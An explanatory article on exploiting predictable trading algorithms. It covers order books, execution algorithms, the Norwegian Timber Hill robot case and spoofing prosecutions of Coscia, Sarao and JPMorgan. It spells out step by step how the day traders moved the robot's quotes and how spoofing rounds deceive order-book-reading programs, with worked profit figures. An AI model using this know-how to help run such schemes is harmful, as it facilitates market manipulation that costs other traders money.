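# Reverse-engineering and front-running of predictable trading algorithms

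## Trading algorithms and the ways they can be exploited

A trading algorithm is a computer program that decides when to send orders to a financial market, at what price and in what quantity. Föllmer and Schied (2013) observed in *Probabilistic aspects of finance* that such programs already placed the vast majority of orders in equity markets. Some earn a small margin by quoting prices at which anyone can trade. Others carry out decisions that people have already made, such as a pension fund's decision to buy a million shares. High-frequency traders (HFTs) are firms whose programs run very fast and hold each position only briefly.

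Other traders may be able to reverse-engineer a predictable trading program without seeing its code, by working out its rule from the orders and trades that appear in market data. They can then trade ahead of the program's next order or create market conditions that make it trade badly. Their profit comes at the expense of the program's owner or the owner's client.

### The order book and the market maker

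Most trading in shares, options and futures runs through a limit order book, a list of orders waiting to trade. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price its sender will accept, and it stays in the book until another order matches it or its sender withdraws it. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades at the best prices available. The bid is the highest price at which somebody is waiting to buy, the ask is the lowest price at which somebody is waiting to sell, and the spread is the gap between them. Orders at better prices trade first, and most exchanges rank visible orders at the same price by arrival time, earliest first.

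Hasbrouck (2024), in *Securities Trading*, teaches the mechanism with a small book like this one:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50.12 | | 1,000 |
| $50.11 | | 500 |
| $50.10 | | 400 |
| $50.05 | 1,000 | |
| $50.04 | 500 | |
| $50.03 | 400 | |

Suppose a trader sends an order to sell 1,200 shares at $50.04 or better. The first 1,000 go to the buyer at $50.05 and the other 200 to the buyer at $50.04. The best bid is now a cent lower, though nothing has happened to the company.

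This works only if someone has orders waiting in the book, often a market maker, a trader who continuously quotes a price to buy and a price to sell. *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a consultation paper from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, attributes market makers' profits to the spread between those prices, plus the rebates that some exchanges pay for orders that wait in the book. A market maker who buys at $50.05 and sells at $50.10 earns five cents a share if the price stays put. If many more sellers follow the first, the price falls and the market maker is left with shares worth less than they cost. Market-making programs therefore revise their quotes constantly, and the paper mentions cancellation rates of 90 percent or more.

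### Why a large order moves the price

Price impact is the price change that an order causes, against the trader who sent it. It arises partly because the order book is small relative to daily volume. *Optimal Execution in a Multiplayer Model of Transient Price Impact* (Strehle, 2019) cites earlier research showing that, for large US stocks, all the orders waiting in the book at a given moment add up to only about 1 percent of a day's trading. A fund that wants to buy 5 percent of a day's volume therefore can't get it all from the book at once, whatever price it pays.

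The rest of an order's price impact comes from what other traders infer from it. Traders who see steady buying suspect that the buyer knows something, or that more buying is on its way, and sellers raise their prices before it arrives. Hasbrouck separates the impact that fades once others conclude that the order carried no information from the impact that stays because they think it might have. From one exchange's report on trading in an insurance company's stock in November 2009, he derives an impact of about 1.2 cents a share for a purchase of 100 shares.

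An order can move the price without trading. Beason and Wahal (2020), in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, examined 2.3 million orders that 961 institutions sent to one large broker's algorithms between 2012 and 2016, which the algorithms split into much smaller orders. Ten seconds after an algorithm placed a small order at the far side of the spread (a buy order at the ask, for example), quotes had moved against it by 2.03 basis points, or hundredths of a percent. For small orders that waited at or behind the best price on their own side, the figure was 0.84 basis points. Orders that were never filled also moved prices.

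### How execution algorithms split an order

Institutions respond by hiding the full size of their orders. An execution algorithm splits the full order, called the parent order, into small child orders and sends these out over time and across trading venues. In Beason and Wahal's data, the average parent order was for $287,000, ran for 84 minutes and made up 4.8 percent of the trading in its stock during that time. It produced 126 child orders, of which 38 traded. The median parent order was for only $17,000, so a minority of large orders pulls the averages up. Execution cost an average of 7.33 basis points relative to the price before the order began, or roughly $210 on an order of average size.

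The simplest schedule is TWAP, short for time-weighted average price, which spreads the order evenly over time. In Hasbrouck's example, a purchase of 80,000 shares over four hours is split into 20,000 an hour, or 1,000 every three minutes. VWAP, the volume-weighted version, spreads the order in proportion to the market's usual volume, which is high after the opening, falls around midday and rises again toward the close. In his illustrative figures for a purchase of 5,000 shares, the algorithm schedules 492 for the first half hour, 264 for the half hour that starts at noon and 533 for the last. The schedule is based on average volume over previous days, and anyone with the same trading data can compute it.

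Funds use such predictable algorithms partly because the average prices they track make brokers easy to check. A fund that paid $10.20 a share while the market's volume-weighted average price (VWAP) was $10.15 can ask its broker to explain the five-cent difference. The research firm Coalition Greenwich counted VWAP among the three most popular algorithmic strategies of 2020.

Other algorithms trade a fixed share of actual market volume. On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund group used one to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It targeted 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. Meanwhile, high-frequency traders were trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 net, according to the official inquiry quoted by Föllmer and Schied. These trades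 counted as volume, so the algorithm's rule called for faster selling into a falling market. The index future fell about 6 percent within minutes, and Hasbrouck treats the fund's order as the trigger of this "flash crash". The algorithm would have responded the same way to volume that someone had created on purpose.

### What trading ahead costs: an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A stock trades at $10.00. Every 10,000 shares bought push the price up by one cent, and every 10,000 sold push it down by one cent. A fund buys 100,000 shares in ten slices of 10,000. As in Hasbrouck's model of order splitting, each slice pays the price that includes its own impact, so the fund pays $10.01, then $10.02, and so on up to $10.10. The average is $10.055, which is $5,500 more in all than the starting price would have cost. Splitting helps, since a single trade for the whole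 quantity would cost $10.10 a share. With n equal slices the average price is

$10.00 + $0.10 × (n + 1) / (2n)

and this falls toward $10.05 as the slices get smaller.

Now someone who expects the order buys 20,000 shares first, in two equal lots at $10.01 and $10.02. The fund's ten slices then cost $10.03 to $10.12 a share. Its average price rises to $10.075, so it pays $2,000 more in total. The early buyer then sells the 20,000 shares at $10.11 and $10.10 and gains about $1,800. The remaining $200 goes to other traders. Smaller slices would not have protected the fund, because it would still have paid two cents more for each of its 100,000 shares.

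The early buyer has paid an average of $10.015 a share before the fund acts, and the outcome depends on what the fund does.

| The fund's next move | Early buyer's average sale price | Early buyer's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys 100,000 shares | $10.105 | +$1,800 |
| Buys 50,000, then cancels | $10.055 | +$800 |
| Does not trade | $10.005 | −$200 |
| Sells 100,000 shares | $9.905 | −$2,200 |

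If the only two possibilities were a purchase of 100,000 shares and no order at all, the early buyer would profit on average as long as the chance of the purchase was above 10 percent. When a large order is certain and only its direction is in doubt, the early buyer needs to be right more than 55 percent of the time, because buying ahead of a large sale loses far more money than buying ahead of no order.

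The example assumes that impact is linear, so that twice the shares move the price twice as far, and lasting, so that the price stays where the trades leave it. Real impact departs from both assumptions, and for split orders it grows more nearly with the square root of their size. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) found that, in its simulated market, this pattern required both the splitting of large orders and HFTs refilling the book between the child orders. Under a square-root law, if 100,000 shares still move the price by ten cents, 20,000 shares move it by about 4.5 cents instead of two, so getting in early costs more.

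Price impact also fades. If the early buyer's two-cent impact fades before the fund starts buying, the fund loses nothing, and if the fund's ten-cent impact fades before the early buyer sells, the early buyer makes no profit. Föllmer and Schied report a model in which impact fades so fast that a competitor who spots a large trader does better to trade with it than to race it. But in Strehle's model, where impact decays exponentially, traders who anticipate a large order still raise its cost significantly.

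### Three routes of exploitation

An exploiter can forecast an order, provoke one, or learn of one from somebody who handles it.

Forecasting, which the SEC calls order anticipation, means trading on predictions of other people's orders made from public data. The forecaster must know whether an order is to buy or sell, roughly how much of it remains and when the rest will trade. Strehle describes an easy target, an algorithm that trades every thirty seconds for a whole day, more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. An observer with detailed market data can detect the pattern, buy a little ahead of each purchase and sell straight after it. Some traders also "ping" the market by sending orders to various venues to find out whether a large buyer is there.

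According to the SEC, a trader who anticipates a large buy order has some protection against loss, because they can sell to the large buyer if the price turns. That protection ends when the buyer stops buying, and institutions cap the price they will pay and cancel orders. The parent orders in Beason and Wahal's sample were for more than $675 billion of stock, but only $388 billion traded. Even a trader who had correctly guessed the size of every order at the start would have badly overestimated how much would trade.

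To provoke an order from a trading program, an exploiter must know the program's rule: which market event it reacts to, in which direction, by how much and how soon. No large order has to exist beforehand. Two Norwegian day traders exploited a market maker's robot in this way. Other exploiters use spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel so that people or programs react to false supply or demand. In Hasbrouck's illustration, the trader offering 400 shares at $50.10 in the book above adds a bid for 20,000 shares at $50.03. Others take it for heavy demand, one of them buys her shares at $50.10, and she cancels the bid. She makes five cents a share, or $20 in total, more than she would have by selling at the best bid. If a very large sell order had arrived before she canceled, she would have bought about $1 million of stock she didn't want. An exploiter who buys shares to set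 off a program runs a different risk, because the program's owner may have changed the rule in the meantime.

An intermediary can trade ahead of an investor without forecasting the investor's orders or tricking the algorithm, because it receives those orders directly. According to a 2021 report by SEC staff, an investor's order goes to a broker and from there to an exchange, an alternative trading venue or an off-exchange market maker. The broker whose algorithm splits the order receives the whole parent order, including its size, its time limits and any cap on price, while a venue receives only the child orders sent to it. An insider, or an outsider whom the insider tells, needs to know what the investor still intends to trade but does not need to understand the algorithm. The trade can still go wrong, because the fund may cancel its order and the insider does not know what everyone else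 will do. In the invented example, if bad news lowers the price by ten cents before the early buyer sells, the $1,800 gain becomes a $200 loss.

Front-running, in the loose sense that Strehle uses, means trading ahead of an order that the trader knows about or expects, regardless of where the information came from. In law, it usually means trading ahead of an order by breaching a duty to the investor behind it or by misusing confidential information about it. The SEC described this conduct as already prohibited and distinguished it from anticipating orders using public data.

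## Two Norwegian day traders and the Timber Hill robot, 2007 to 2012

Between November 2007 and March 2008, two men trading over the internet on the Oslo stock exchange made money by getting a market maker's program to change its prices. They did not know each other and had found the same weakness independently. The fullest account is *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the judgment in which Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett) acquitted them. The judgment does not name them, but AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a reprint of a Financial Times report, identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby.

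Both were day traders, who tried to profit from price swings within the day and held no shares overnight. The program belonged to Timber Hill, an automated trading subsidiary of the US company Interactive Brokers. It usually kept a buy order and a sell order in the market all day for each of the three shares at issue (Hafslund B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell B), which few other people traded.

### How the men moved the robot's quotes

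Timber Hill's robot raised its prices after every purchase, even when the buyer took only a few of the shares it offered. The two men noticed this by watching orders and trades, and guessed that they were dealing with a computer. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age.

According to Norway's Supreme Court, the trades then followed three phases. The trader began by buying a fairly large block of shares at the robot's asking price, before anything had moved its quotes. He learned from the trade confirmation that the seller was Timber Hill. Meanwhile, the robot raised both its buying and selling prices.

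In the second phase he bought far fewer shares at the new asking price. The robot withdrew the rest of its offer and raised both quotes again. He repeated this until the robot's buying price was far enough above what he had paid for the large block.

Finally he sold everything back to the robot, this time matching the full quantity it offered to buy. It lowered its quotes after each sale, so the last shares sold for less than the first. The men also ran the sequence in reverse, making a large sale, pushing the quotes down with several small ones, and then buying the shares back at a lower price.

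### An example with round numbers

Suppose the robot offers to buy at 99 kroner and sell at 100. It raises both prices by 0.5 after any purchase and lowers both by 0.5 after any sale. These figures are invented, but the court described this sequence.

| Trader's action | Price | Robot's quotes afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys 1,000 | 100 | 99.5 / 100.5 |
| Buys 10 | 100.5 | 100 / 101 |
| Buys 10 | 101 | 100.5 / 101.5 |
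| Buys 10 | 101.5 | 101 / 102 |
| Buys 10 | 102 | 101.5 / 102.5 |
| Buys 10 | 102.5 | 102 / 103 |
| Sells 350 | 102 | 101.5 / 102.5 |
| Sells 350 | 101.5 | 101 / 102 |
| Sells 350 | 101 | 100.5 / 101.5 |

He pays 105,075 kroner for 1,050 shares and sells them for 106,575, a profit of 1,500 that comes entirely from the large block. He buys and sells the 50 shares in the small lots at the same average price, 101.5 kroner, so moving the robot's prices costs him nothing. Without any small purchases he would lose 1,000 kroner. With two he would lose 15, and with three he would gain about 485.

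The scheme was fragile, though. If a stranger sells a single share to the robot just before the trader starts selling, the quotes drop by half a krone and the trader earns 525 kroner less on his 1,050 shares. Three such sales would leave him with a loss of 75 kroner. The court treated thin trading as central to the scheme because it meant hardly anyone else was there to disturb the prices. The men also had to be quick, and often finished the whole sequence within a few minutes.

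The robot's mistake was to ignore volume. Suppose instead that it moves its quotes in proportion to the size of each trade, by 0.5 per 1,000 shares. The first purchase still raises the quotes by 0.5, but each purchase of ten shares raises them by only 0.005. The robot is then bidding 99.525 when the trader starts to sell, and the same trades lose him 708 kroner.

More small purchases wouldn't help him. Under the proportional rule the quotes depend only on how many shares he has bought from the robot on balance, so a hundred lots of ten raise them exactly as much as one lot of 1,000. If he buys any number of shares and sells them all back, his loss is

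½ × the sum, over all his trades, of x × (1 − 0.0005x)

where x is the number of shares in a trade, 1 is the robot's spread and 0.0005 is the price move per share. Every term is positive as long as each trade is for fewer than 2,000 shares. The size limit matters because the buyer gets a whole lot at the old price. If the robot were willing to trade 3,000 shares at a time, he could buy them all at 100, which would lift the buying price to 100.5, and sell them straight back for a profit of 1,500 kroner. So a robot that scaled its response to volume, and also limited how much it offered at one price, would have been safe from this scheme.

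### From alarms to the Supreme Court

The pattern set off automatic alarms in the exchange's surveillance system. In *Robotsaken* ("the robot case"), a presentation for securities firms, Kjøde (2010) reported that the exchange had examined well over 100 episodes. Only three member firms took part in all of them, and in most they accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the volume. On March 14, 2008, trading in Odfjell B became so volatile that the head of surveillance halted it. Larsen later said his problems began when he was "bored in Florida", waiting for his family to wake up, and placed some larger trades.

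Prosecutors charged the men with market manipulation in June 2010, and Oslo District Court convicted both that October.

| | Instances charged | Gross gain | Suspended sentence | Confiscation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First defendant | 42 | NOK 243,000 | 120 days | NOK 165,000 |
| Second defendant | 30 | NOK 156,442 | 90 days | NOK 105,000 |

The gains come to about 5,500 kroner per instance, before brokerage fees. They include some failures, as the men occasionally lost money.

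In a passage that Kjøde quotes, the district court warned that such trading could spread if the law allowed it, and that the resulting volatility might scare investors away. The Borgarting Court of Appeal acquitted both men on October 18, 2011. By then nobody disputed the facts, so the prosecution's appeal to the Supreme Court concerned only the law. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal on May 2, 2012, by three votes to two.

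### Within the wording of the ban

Norwegian law defined market manipulation to include trades likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that secured an abnormal or artificial price. Despite their split, all five judges at Norges Høyesterett found that the men's conduct met both descriptions.

Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, accepted that much ordinary share trading aims only to profit from short-term price swings, but these two men had created the swings. She considered the prices artificial because they came from the men's use of the robot's automatic response, not from normal supply and demand. It didn't matter that the prices lasted only minutes. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled that an artificial price need not last for any particular time, in a case where a trader had held a price down for one second.

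But the wording covered far more than lawmakers could have wanted to punish. Webster gave the example of an investor who places only small orders to hide how many shares he wants and avoid driving up the price. He too gives a misleading signal about demand. Execution algorithms do this for pension funds every day, and a literal reading of the ban would have made using them a crime.

Norwegian courts apply an unwritten reservation to criminal laws for conduct that fits the wording but that lawmakers did not mean to punish. The judges disagreed about whether the reservation covered the two day traders. Webster gave the most weight to how the market regarded the conduct and whether it had harmed the market, or could have.

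### The majority and the dissent

Webster conceded that the men had clearly meant to manipulate the price and that she could find no worthy purpose in it. She weighed this against the testimony of the two court-appointed experts, who said that people in the market generally accepted such trading. The men had traded openly and given no false information. They had risked their own money in real trades, and they were too small to do the market much harm. The experts thought that because the men usually left part of the robot's offer untouched, other traders had not taken the purchases as a sign that the price was too low.

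She also thought the men had helped remove an inefficiency, since Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way. She saw what they had done as resembling much ordinary trading, which consists of predicting what others will do and adapting to it.

Finally, Webster argued more generally that a firm programming a trading robot tries to earn as much as it can from automation. The firm may sensibly accept that rational counterparties will sometimes profit from the program's predictable behavior, because removing the weakness could cost more than the losses. She was reluctant to use criminal law to limit how other investors may adapt to a pattern that a firm has programmed in advance. Automated trading had grown since the men traded. In *Roboter på børs*, a journalist's account of his investigation of the exchange, Nilsen (2013) recalled almost no automated trading in Oslo in 2008. By November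 2011, robots were placing more than 95 percent of the orders.

Judge Tønder argued in dissent that the men's trading was not legitimate because they had created artificial prices solely to profit from them. Other lawful trading that affects prices, such as buying to stabilize a share after a company issues new stock, has a purpose beyond profiting from the price change. Tønder added that the brokerage trade's opinion did not settle the matter, because the law gave the financial regulator the power to approve market practices. The men could have reported the flaw to the regulator if they had wanted to expose it, but they exploited it for months until the exchange caught them.

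In dissent, Tønder also rejected the idea that the men had merely beaten a bad trader. A person making the robot's trades would soon notice the losses and stop. The robot could not, and kept repeating its mistake until the people responsible for it found out. Each time, the public price of the share was wrong, and Tønder considered this the central issue. The small sums did not matter to Tønder, because the men had traded for a living and repeated the scheme dozens of times. Nobody had proved a loss to anyone except Timber Hill, but the head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets had contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares had affected the prices of the bank's derivatives.

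The majority's point about openness is weaker than it sounds, because anyone could watch the trades but their purpose was not public. Webster herself had written that only a trained eye could see through the trades, partly because other investors could not tell that a single person was behind them. They could see only that the orders came through the same broker.

Her argument about business decisions is stronger as a reason for caution in criminal law. But it describes a choice that a firm might make, and Webster did not find that Timber Hill had made it. A firm that doesn't know about a weakness has not accepted its cost. Tønder is right that the robot could not notice its losses, but that doesn't settle who should have been watching. Timber Hill could see its own trades, and the two men were buying from it and selling back to it within minutes. Prosecutors had not charged Timber Hill,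 though Kjøde noted that the exchange had received many inquiries about whether the firm had a duty of care when it let a machine trade.

Webster reached her conclusion "under tvil", with doubt. One more vote for Tønder's view would have convicted both men.

### How far the ruling reaches

Many Norwegians had already sided with the traders. A reporter quoted by AmCham Norway called the prosecution one of the most unpopular he had seen in the country, partly because people thought trading robots gave large financial firms an unfair advantage. Larsen's lawyer welcomed the acquittal but regretted that the court had not made the rules on manipulation clearer.

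A month after the ruling, the prosecutor asked in a presentation, *Robotsaken* (Knudsen 2012), whether anyone was now free to manipulate the market when the counterparty was a robot. He pointed out that all five judges had found that the law's definition of manipulation was met, and that new EU rules were on the way. In 2026, a case over baited trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain also ended in acquittal.

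Finanstilsynet, Norway's financial regulator, has since read the 2012 ruling narrowly. In *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, it fined a day trader who moved prices, often those set by an algorithm, with orders that the trader then canceled or moved out of reach. It held that Larsen and Veiby's acquittal did not apply, because they had made real trades and the EU's Market Abuse Regulation had since broadened the definition of manipulation.

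Real trades are not a sufficient defense under the newer rules either. Finansdepartementet (2025), the Norwegian finance ministry, upheld a fine of NOK 100,000 against an investor who had made 196 tiny purchases of one company's shares in 2023, many of which raised the price noticeably. He had paid more in brokerage fees than the shares cost, and the ministry concluded that he had no genuine wish to buy them. The fine was administrative, not criminal, and the investor was not trying to trigger a robot. But the ministry's reasoning fits the small purchases in the second phase of the Timber Hill trades, which Webster found were made mainly to change the robot's price.

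## Spoofing, or false orders that make algorithms move the price

The two Norwegian day traders moved a robot's quotes with real purchases and sales, but a spoofer gets the same effect with orders she plans to cancel. This works because many programs use the list of waiting orders to predict the price. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) quote the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, as saying that many traders compare the total bids with the total offers before they trade.

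### The order book as a forecast

If buyers are waiting for 4,500 shares at the best bid and sellers offer only 500 at the best ask, a few purchases will use up the offers and the price will rise. Sellers who notice the long line of buyers may raise their prices even sooner. *Endogenous Formation of Limit Order Books* (2016) measures this imbalance as

I = B / A − 1

where B is the quantity waiting at the best bid and A the quantity waiting at the best ask. Another common version is (B − A) / (B + A), which runs from −1 when nearly everyone is selling to +1 when nearly everyone is buying.

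Spoofing can fool a program that counts orders because placing or canceling an order is usually free, and the program can't tell which orders their senders want to trade. In the following invented example, a spoofer wants to sell 100 shares above the market price.

| Moment | Best bid | Best ask | (B − A) / (B + A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the spoof | 500 at $20.00 | 500 at $20.01 | 0 |
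| She offers her 100 shares at $20.02 and bids for 4,000 at $20.00 | 4,500 at $20.00 | 500 at $20.01 | 0.8 |
| Programs buy the 500 shares on offer and bid $20.01 for more | 300 at $20.01 | 100 at $20.02 | 0.5 |
| A program buys her 100 shares, she cancels her bid, and the other traders go back to their old prices | 500 at $20.00 | 500 at $20.01 | 0 |

She has sold at $20.02, when an immediate sale would have brought $20.00. If she then runs the scheme in reverse and buys the shares back at $19.99, she makes three cents a share, or $3 in all.

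If a large seller fills her false bid before she cancels it, she loses $40 for every cent the price then falls, which is more than she earns in 13 successful rounds. So she has to cancel fast and repeat the trick very often to make it worthwhile, and a computer does both better than a person.

### Michael Coscia's decoy

Michael Coscia traded commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a good at a fixed price on a later date. He told the CFTC that he had watched his screen "for years or weeks" and noticed that more trading happened when one side of the market was larger than the other. He then commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, which he used to create such imbalances. *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the appeal court's opinion by Judge Ripple (2017), gives the details.

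Coscia used the programs for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one round of copper trading, he placed an order to sell five contracts at 32755, just above the market price. His program then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and his five contracts sold. Next, the program did the reverse, placing an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and large sell orders, 184 contracts in all, at 32770 and then 32765. Coscia bought back his five contracts at 32750, and the program canceled the large orders.

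He had gained one tick, the smallest possible price move, on five contracts. The whole round took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated it tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making $1.4 million. That averages at most $70 a round, assuming he ran at least 20,000 rounds. At times his large orders put up to $50 million at risk.

Prosecutors had to prove what Coscia intended, and their best witness was Jeremiah Park, who had designed the programs. Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market, which Park took to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms. The programs canceled the large orders if any part of one traded, as soon as the small order had traded in full, or after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds.

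The trading records fit that account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 percent of Coscia's small orders traded, but only 0.08 percent of his large ones did. On a second exchange, the figures were about 52 percent and 0.5 percent. That exchange's compliance director said that, of the traders they had looked at in the period, only Coscia had completely different cancellation rates for small and large orders. Only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

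The firms that lost money were sophisticated. A witness from Citadel put his firm's loss at $480 in 400 milliseconds, and one from Teza Technologies said he had lost $10,000 in an hour. Alexander Gerko of XTX Markets thought his firm had "probably lost low hundreds of thousands of dollars". Market participants also testified that the large orders had tricked their algorithms, and that some traders had left the market. Nobody could trace thousands of anonymous trades to each loser, so the judges accepted Coscia's gain as an estimate of what the others had lost. Coscia objected that many of them had hedges elsewhere. Judge Ripple answered that a victim's insurance does not cancel the damage.

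A jury convicted him on all counts in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence. The appeal court upheld the conviction and the sentence on August 7, 2017.

### Intent, and the objection that everyone cancels

Congress banned spoofing on CFTC-regulated markets in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The ban does not require proof that the price moved.

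Coscia argued that the ban was too vague to enforce fairly. He said that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders and that nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs. Ripple replied that Coscia's conduct fell so clearly within the ban that he could not rely on doubts about other people's conduct. He added that the intent requirement limits whom prosecutors can charge, because they must prove that a trader meant to cancel an order when placing it. Someone who places a fill-or-kill order, which the exchange cancels unless it can trade in full at once, hopes that it will trade, whereas Coscia's large orders were designed to avoid trading.

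Coscia also argued that his orders were genuine because anyone could have traded against them, and traders did so thousands of times. A Texas court had accepted a similar argument in 2009, finding that propane traders' bids were not misleading because the traders were willing to honor them. Ripple wrote, borrowing words from the government's brief, that Coscia's argument "confuses illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". He distinguished the Texas case because the propane traders had no program to keep their bids from being filled.

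The distinction is sound in principle, but cancellation data alone will rarely show which side of it a trader is on. A market maker's program may also cancel an order after a few milliseconds, or withdraw the rest of one that has partly traded, to avoid holding too much. Coscia's case was unusually easy to prove because he treated two sizes of order in opposite ways and had explained the purpose to a programmer who later testified. Ripple conceded that no single piece of the evidence necessarily established spoofing.

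### Navinder Sarao and the crash of May 6, 2010

Navinder Sarao traded from London in the E-mini S&P, the stock-index future that plunged in the flash crash. According to the CFTC's complaint against him (2015), his program typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once, each one price level from the next, and then kept modifying them. Hedgeweek, summarizing the later court order, reported that on the day of the crash the program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total and modified its orders over 81,000 times, and that only 81 contracts traded.

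These orders were large even for one of the world's busiest futures markets, totaling between $170 million and just over $200 million, or 20 to 29 percent of all the sell orders in the book. According to the complaint, as quoted by the broker Themis Trading, Sarao modified orders for more than 20 million contracts that day, while the rest of the market modified fewer than 19 million.

In 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC (2016) announced that he had also admitted manipulating the E-mini's price by spoofing on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014, including the day of the crash.

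Sarao's part in causing the crash is less certain. According to the CFTC (2016), the court order finds that he contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. It also cites the regulators' earlier report on the crash, which concluded that the imbalance had helped to drain the market of buyers and that this, together with other events, had contributed to the fall. The CFTC's own expert, the finance professor Terence Hendershott, was similarly cautious. In a report excerpted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, he wrote that the program had contributed to conditions "that the regulators say" led to the loss of liquidity. FindKnowDo's legal commentary *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* called the claim that Sarao had caused the crash unsupported.

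The skeptics who doubt that Sarao caused the crash have the better case. He settled, so no trial tested the claim. His program canceled its orders at 1:40 p.m. Chicago time, about five minutes before the price hit bottom, and he admitted manipulating the same market on at least 11 other days, none of which had a crash on that scale. The mutual fund group's algorithm was making real sales that afternoon, worth about twenty times as much as Sarao's orders. Sarao may still have made the fall worse, since hours of false selling pressure could have discouraged buyers whom the market later needed. Nobody has shown how much smaller the fall would have been without him.

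### JPMorgan and the cases since

Spoofing also took place on the trading desks of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, which agreed on September 29, 2020 to pay $920 million over trading in precious metals and US government debt. The CFTC (2020) counted hundreds of thousands of spoof orders over at least eight years. Schoenberg and Robinson (2020), in *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve 'spoofing' case*, reported that 15 traders on two desks had cost other market participants more than $300 million, and that the bank admitted responsibility for their actions.

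The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) broke the sum down into a fine of $436.4 million, restitution of $311.7 million and just over $172 million in surrendered profits. Restitution was therefore close to the estimated losses. The penalty was the largest the CFTC had ever imposed.

The cases of 2026 are much smaller, but they show that some traders still found algorithms that would react to false orders sixteen years after the ban. In May the CFTC settled with a French-American trader for $200,000 over spoofing in Treasury futures (Price, *CFTC Fines Trader $200K For Treasury Futures Spoofing*, 2026). In June a day trader pleaded guilty in California to a scheme that had made him $1.3 million in securities backed by foreign companies (Price, *California Trader Admits To $1.3M Securities Spoofing Scheme*, 2026). In August a Las Vegas trader agreed to pay the SEC $1.5 million over a four-year scheme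 that had generated over $1.1 million (Price, *Nev. Trader To Pay SEC $1.5M To End Spoofing Claims*, 2026).

### Why traders go on reading the book

An obvious defense is to stop using the order book as a signal. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in a longer study also called *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market to find out what would be lost by doing so. In it, 28 or 65 traders bought and sold a single security whose true value drifted over 10,000 time steps. Each trader came to the market about once every 200 steps, received an imprecise estimate of the value and placed an order for one unit.

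The traders could choose between two kinds of strategy. "Zero intelligence" traders set their prices from their own estimate plus a random margin and drew no lessons from other people's orders. "Heuristic belief learning" traders studied recent orders to judge whether a bid at price P would succeed, using

f(P) = S / (S + R)

Here S, the evidence in favor, is the number of past bids at P or lower that traded plus the number of offers at P or lower. R is the number of bids at P or higher that failed to trade. A buyer who values the unit at v picks the price P that maximizes (v − P) × f(P).

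At step 1,000, a spoofer entered with a bid for 200 units, one tick below the best bid. This was far larger than the rest of the book, which held an average of 12 units on each side in markets with 28 traders and 30 units in markets with 65. The false bid never traded, because the simulation let the spoofer cancel and replace it instantly. In the formula, a large unfilled bid raises R for every price at or below its own. Learning buyers therefore estimate that low bids are less likely to trade, and they bid higher.

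Wang and colleagues looked for equilibria, meaning mixes of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy on the list. Without a spoofer, learners were part of the equilibrium in most markets, and they generally made prices more accurate. In a 28-trader market with small shocks and good private information, 88 to 98 percent of traders were learners, and the market achieved about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade. When every trader had to ignore the order book, the market achieved only 92 percent of those gains.

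The spoofer then raised prices in every kind of market that contained learners. In the 28-trader markets, the learners as a group lost an average of 184 units of gain, about 1 percent of the possible total, while the other traders gained 19. In the 65-trader markets, the learners lost 238 and the others gained 40. The other traders ignored the order book, so the false orders could not mislead them, and they profited from the learners' errors.

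Spoofing added little to the manipulator's income. For a trader who bought one unit cheaply and sold it later, it raised the average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one. A real spoofer would trade more than one unit, but would also face the risk that the false orders are executed, which the simulation left out.

When the traders could change strategy in response to spoofing, fewer of them learned from the order book, but in most markets many still did. In the 28-trader example above, 78 percent did. They gained more from the order book than they lost to spoofing, so the market remained vulnerable to it.

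*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated a market with ten traders who used order-book imbalance and 1,000 who did not, and also found that spoofing harmed the ten. The harm increased with the size of the false orders, up to a limit. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Effect of Liquidity*, another simulation study, that spoofing was much less profitable and harmed other traders less in markets with plenty of orders.

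One defense Wang and colleagues tested was to hide the best one, two or four price levels on each side of the book, so that a spoofer has to place false orders further from the best prices. In a 64-trader market with moderate shocks, the honest traders' total gain was about 42,090 with an open book and no spoofing, and about 41,765 when the manipulator could spoof. With one level hidden, it rose to between 41,890 and 42,030, depending on the equilibrium, though each of these figures is uncertain by about 130 either way. In all but one of those equilibria, the manipulator stopped spoofing. Hiding more levels made the learners' forecasts worse, and where the security's value fluctuated a lot, hiding even one level did more harm than good. A spoofer could try to uncover the hidden prices with small test orders, but the effort and the risk of accidental trades outweighed the gain.

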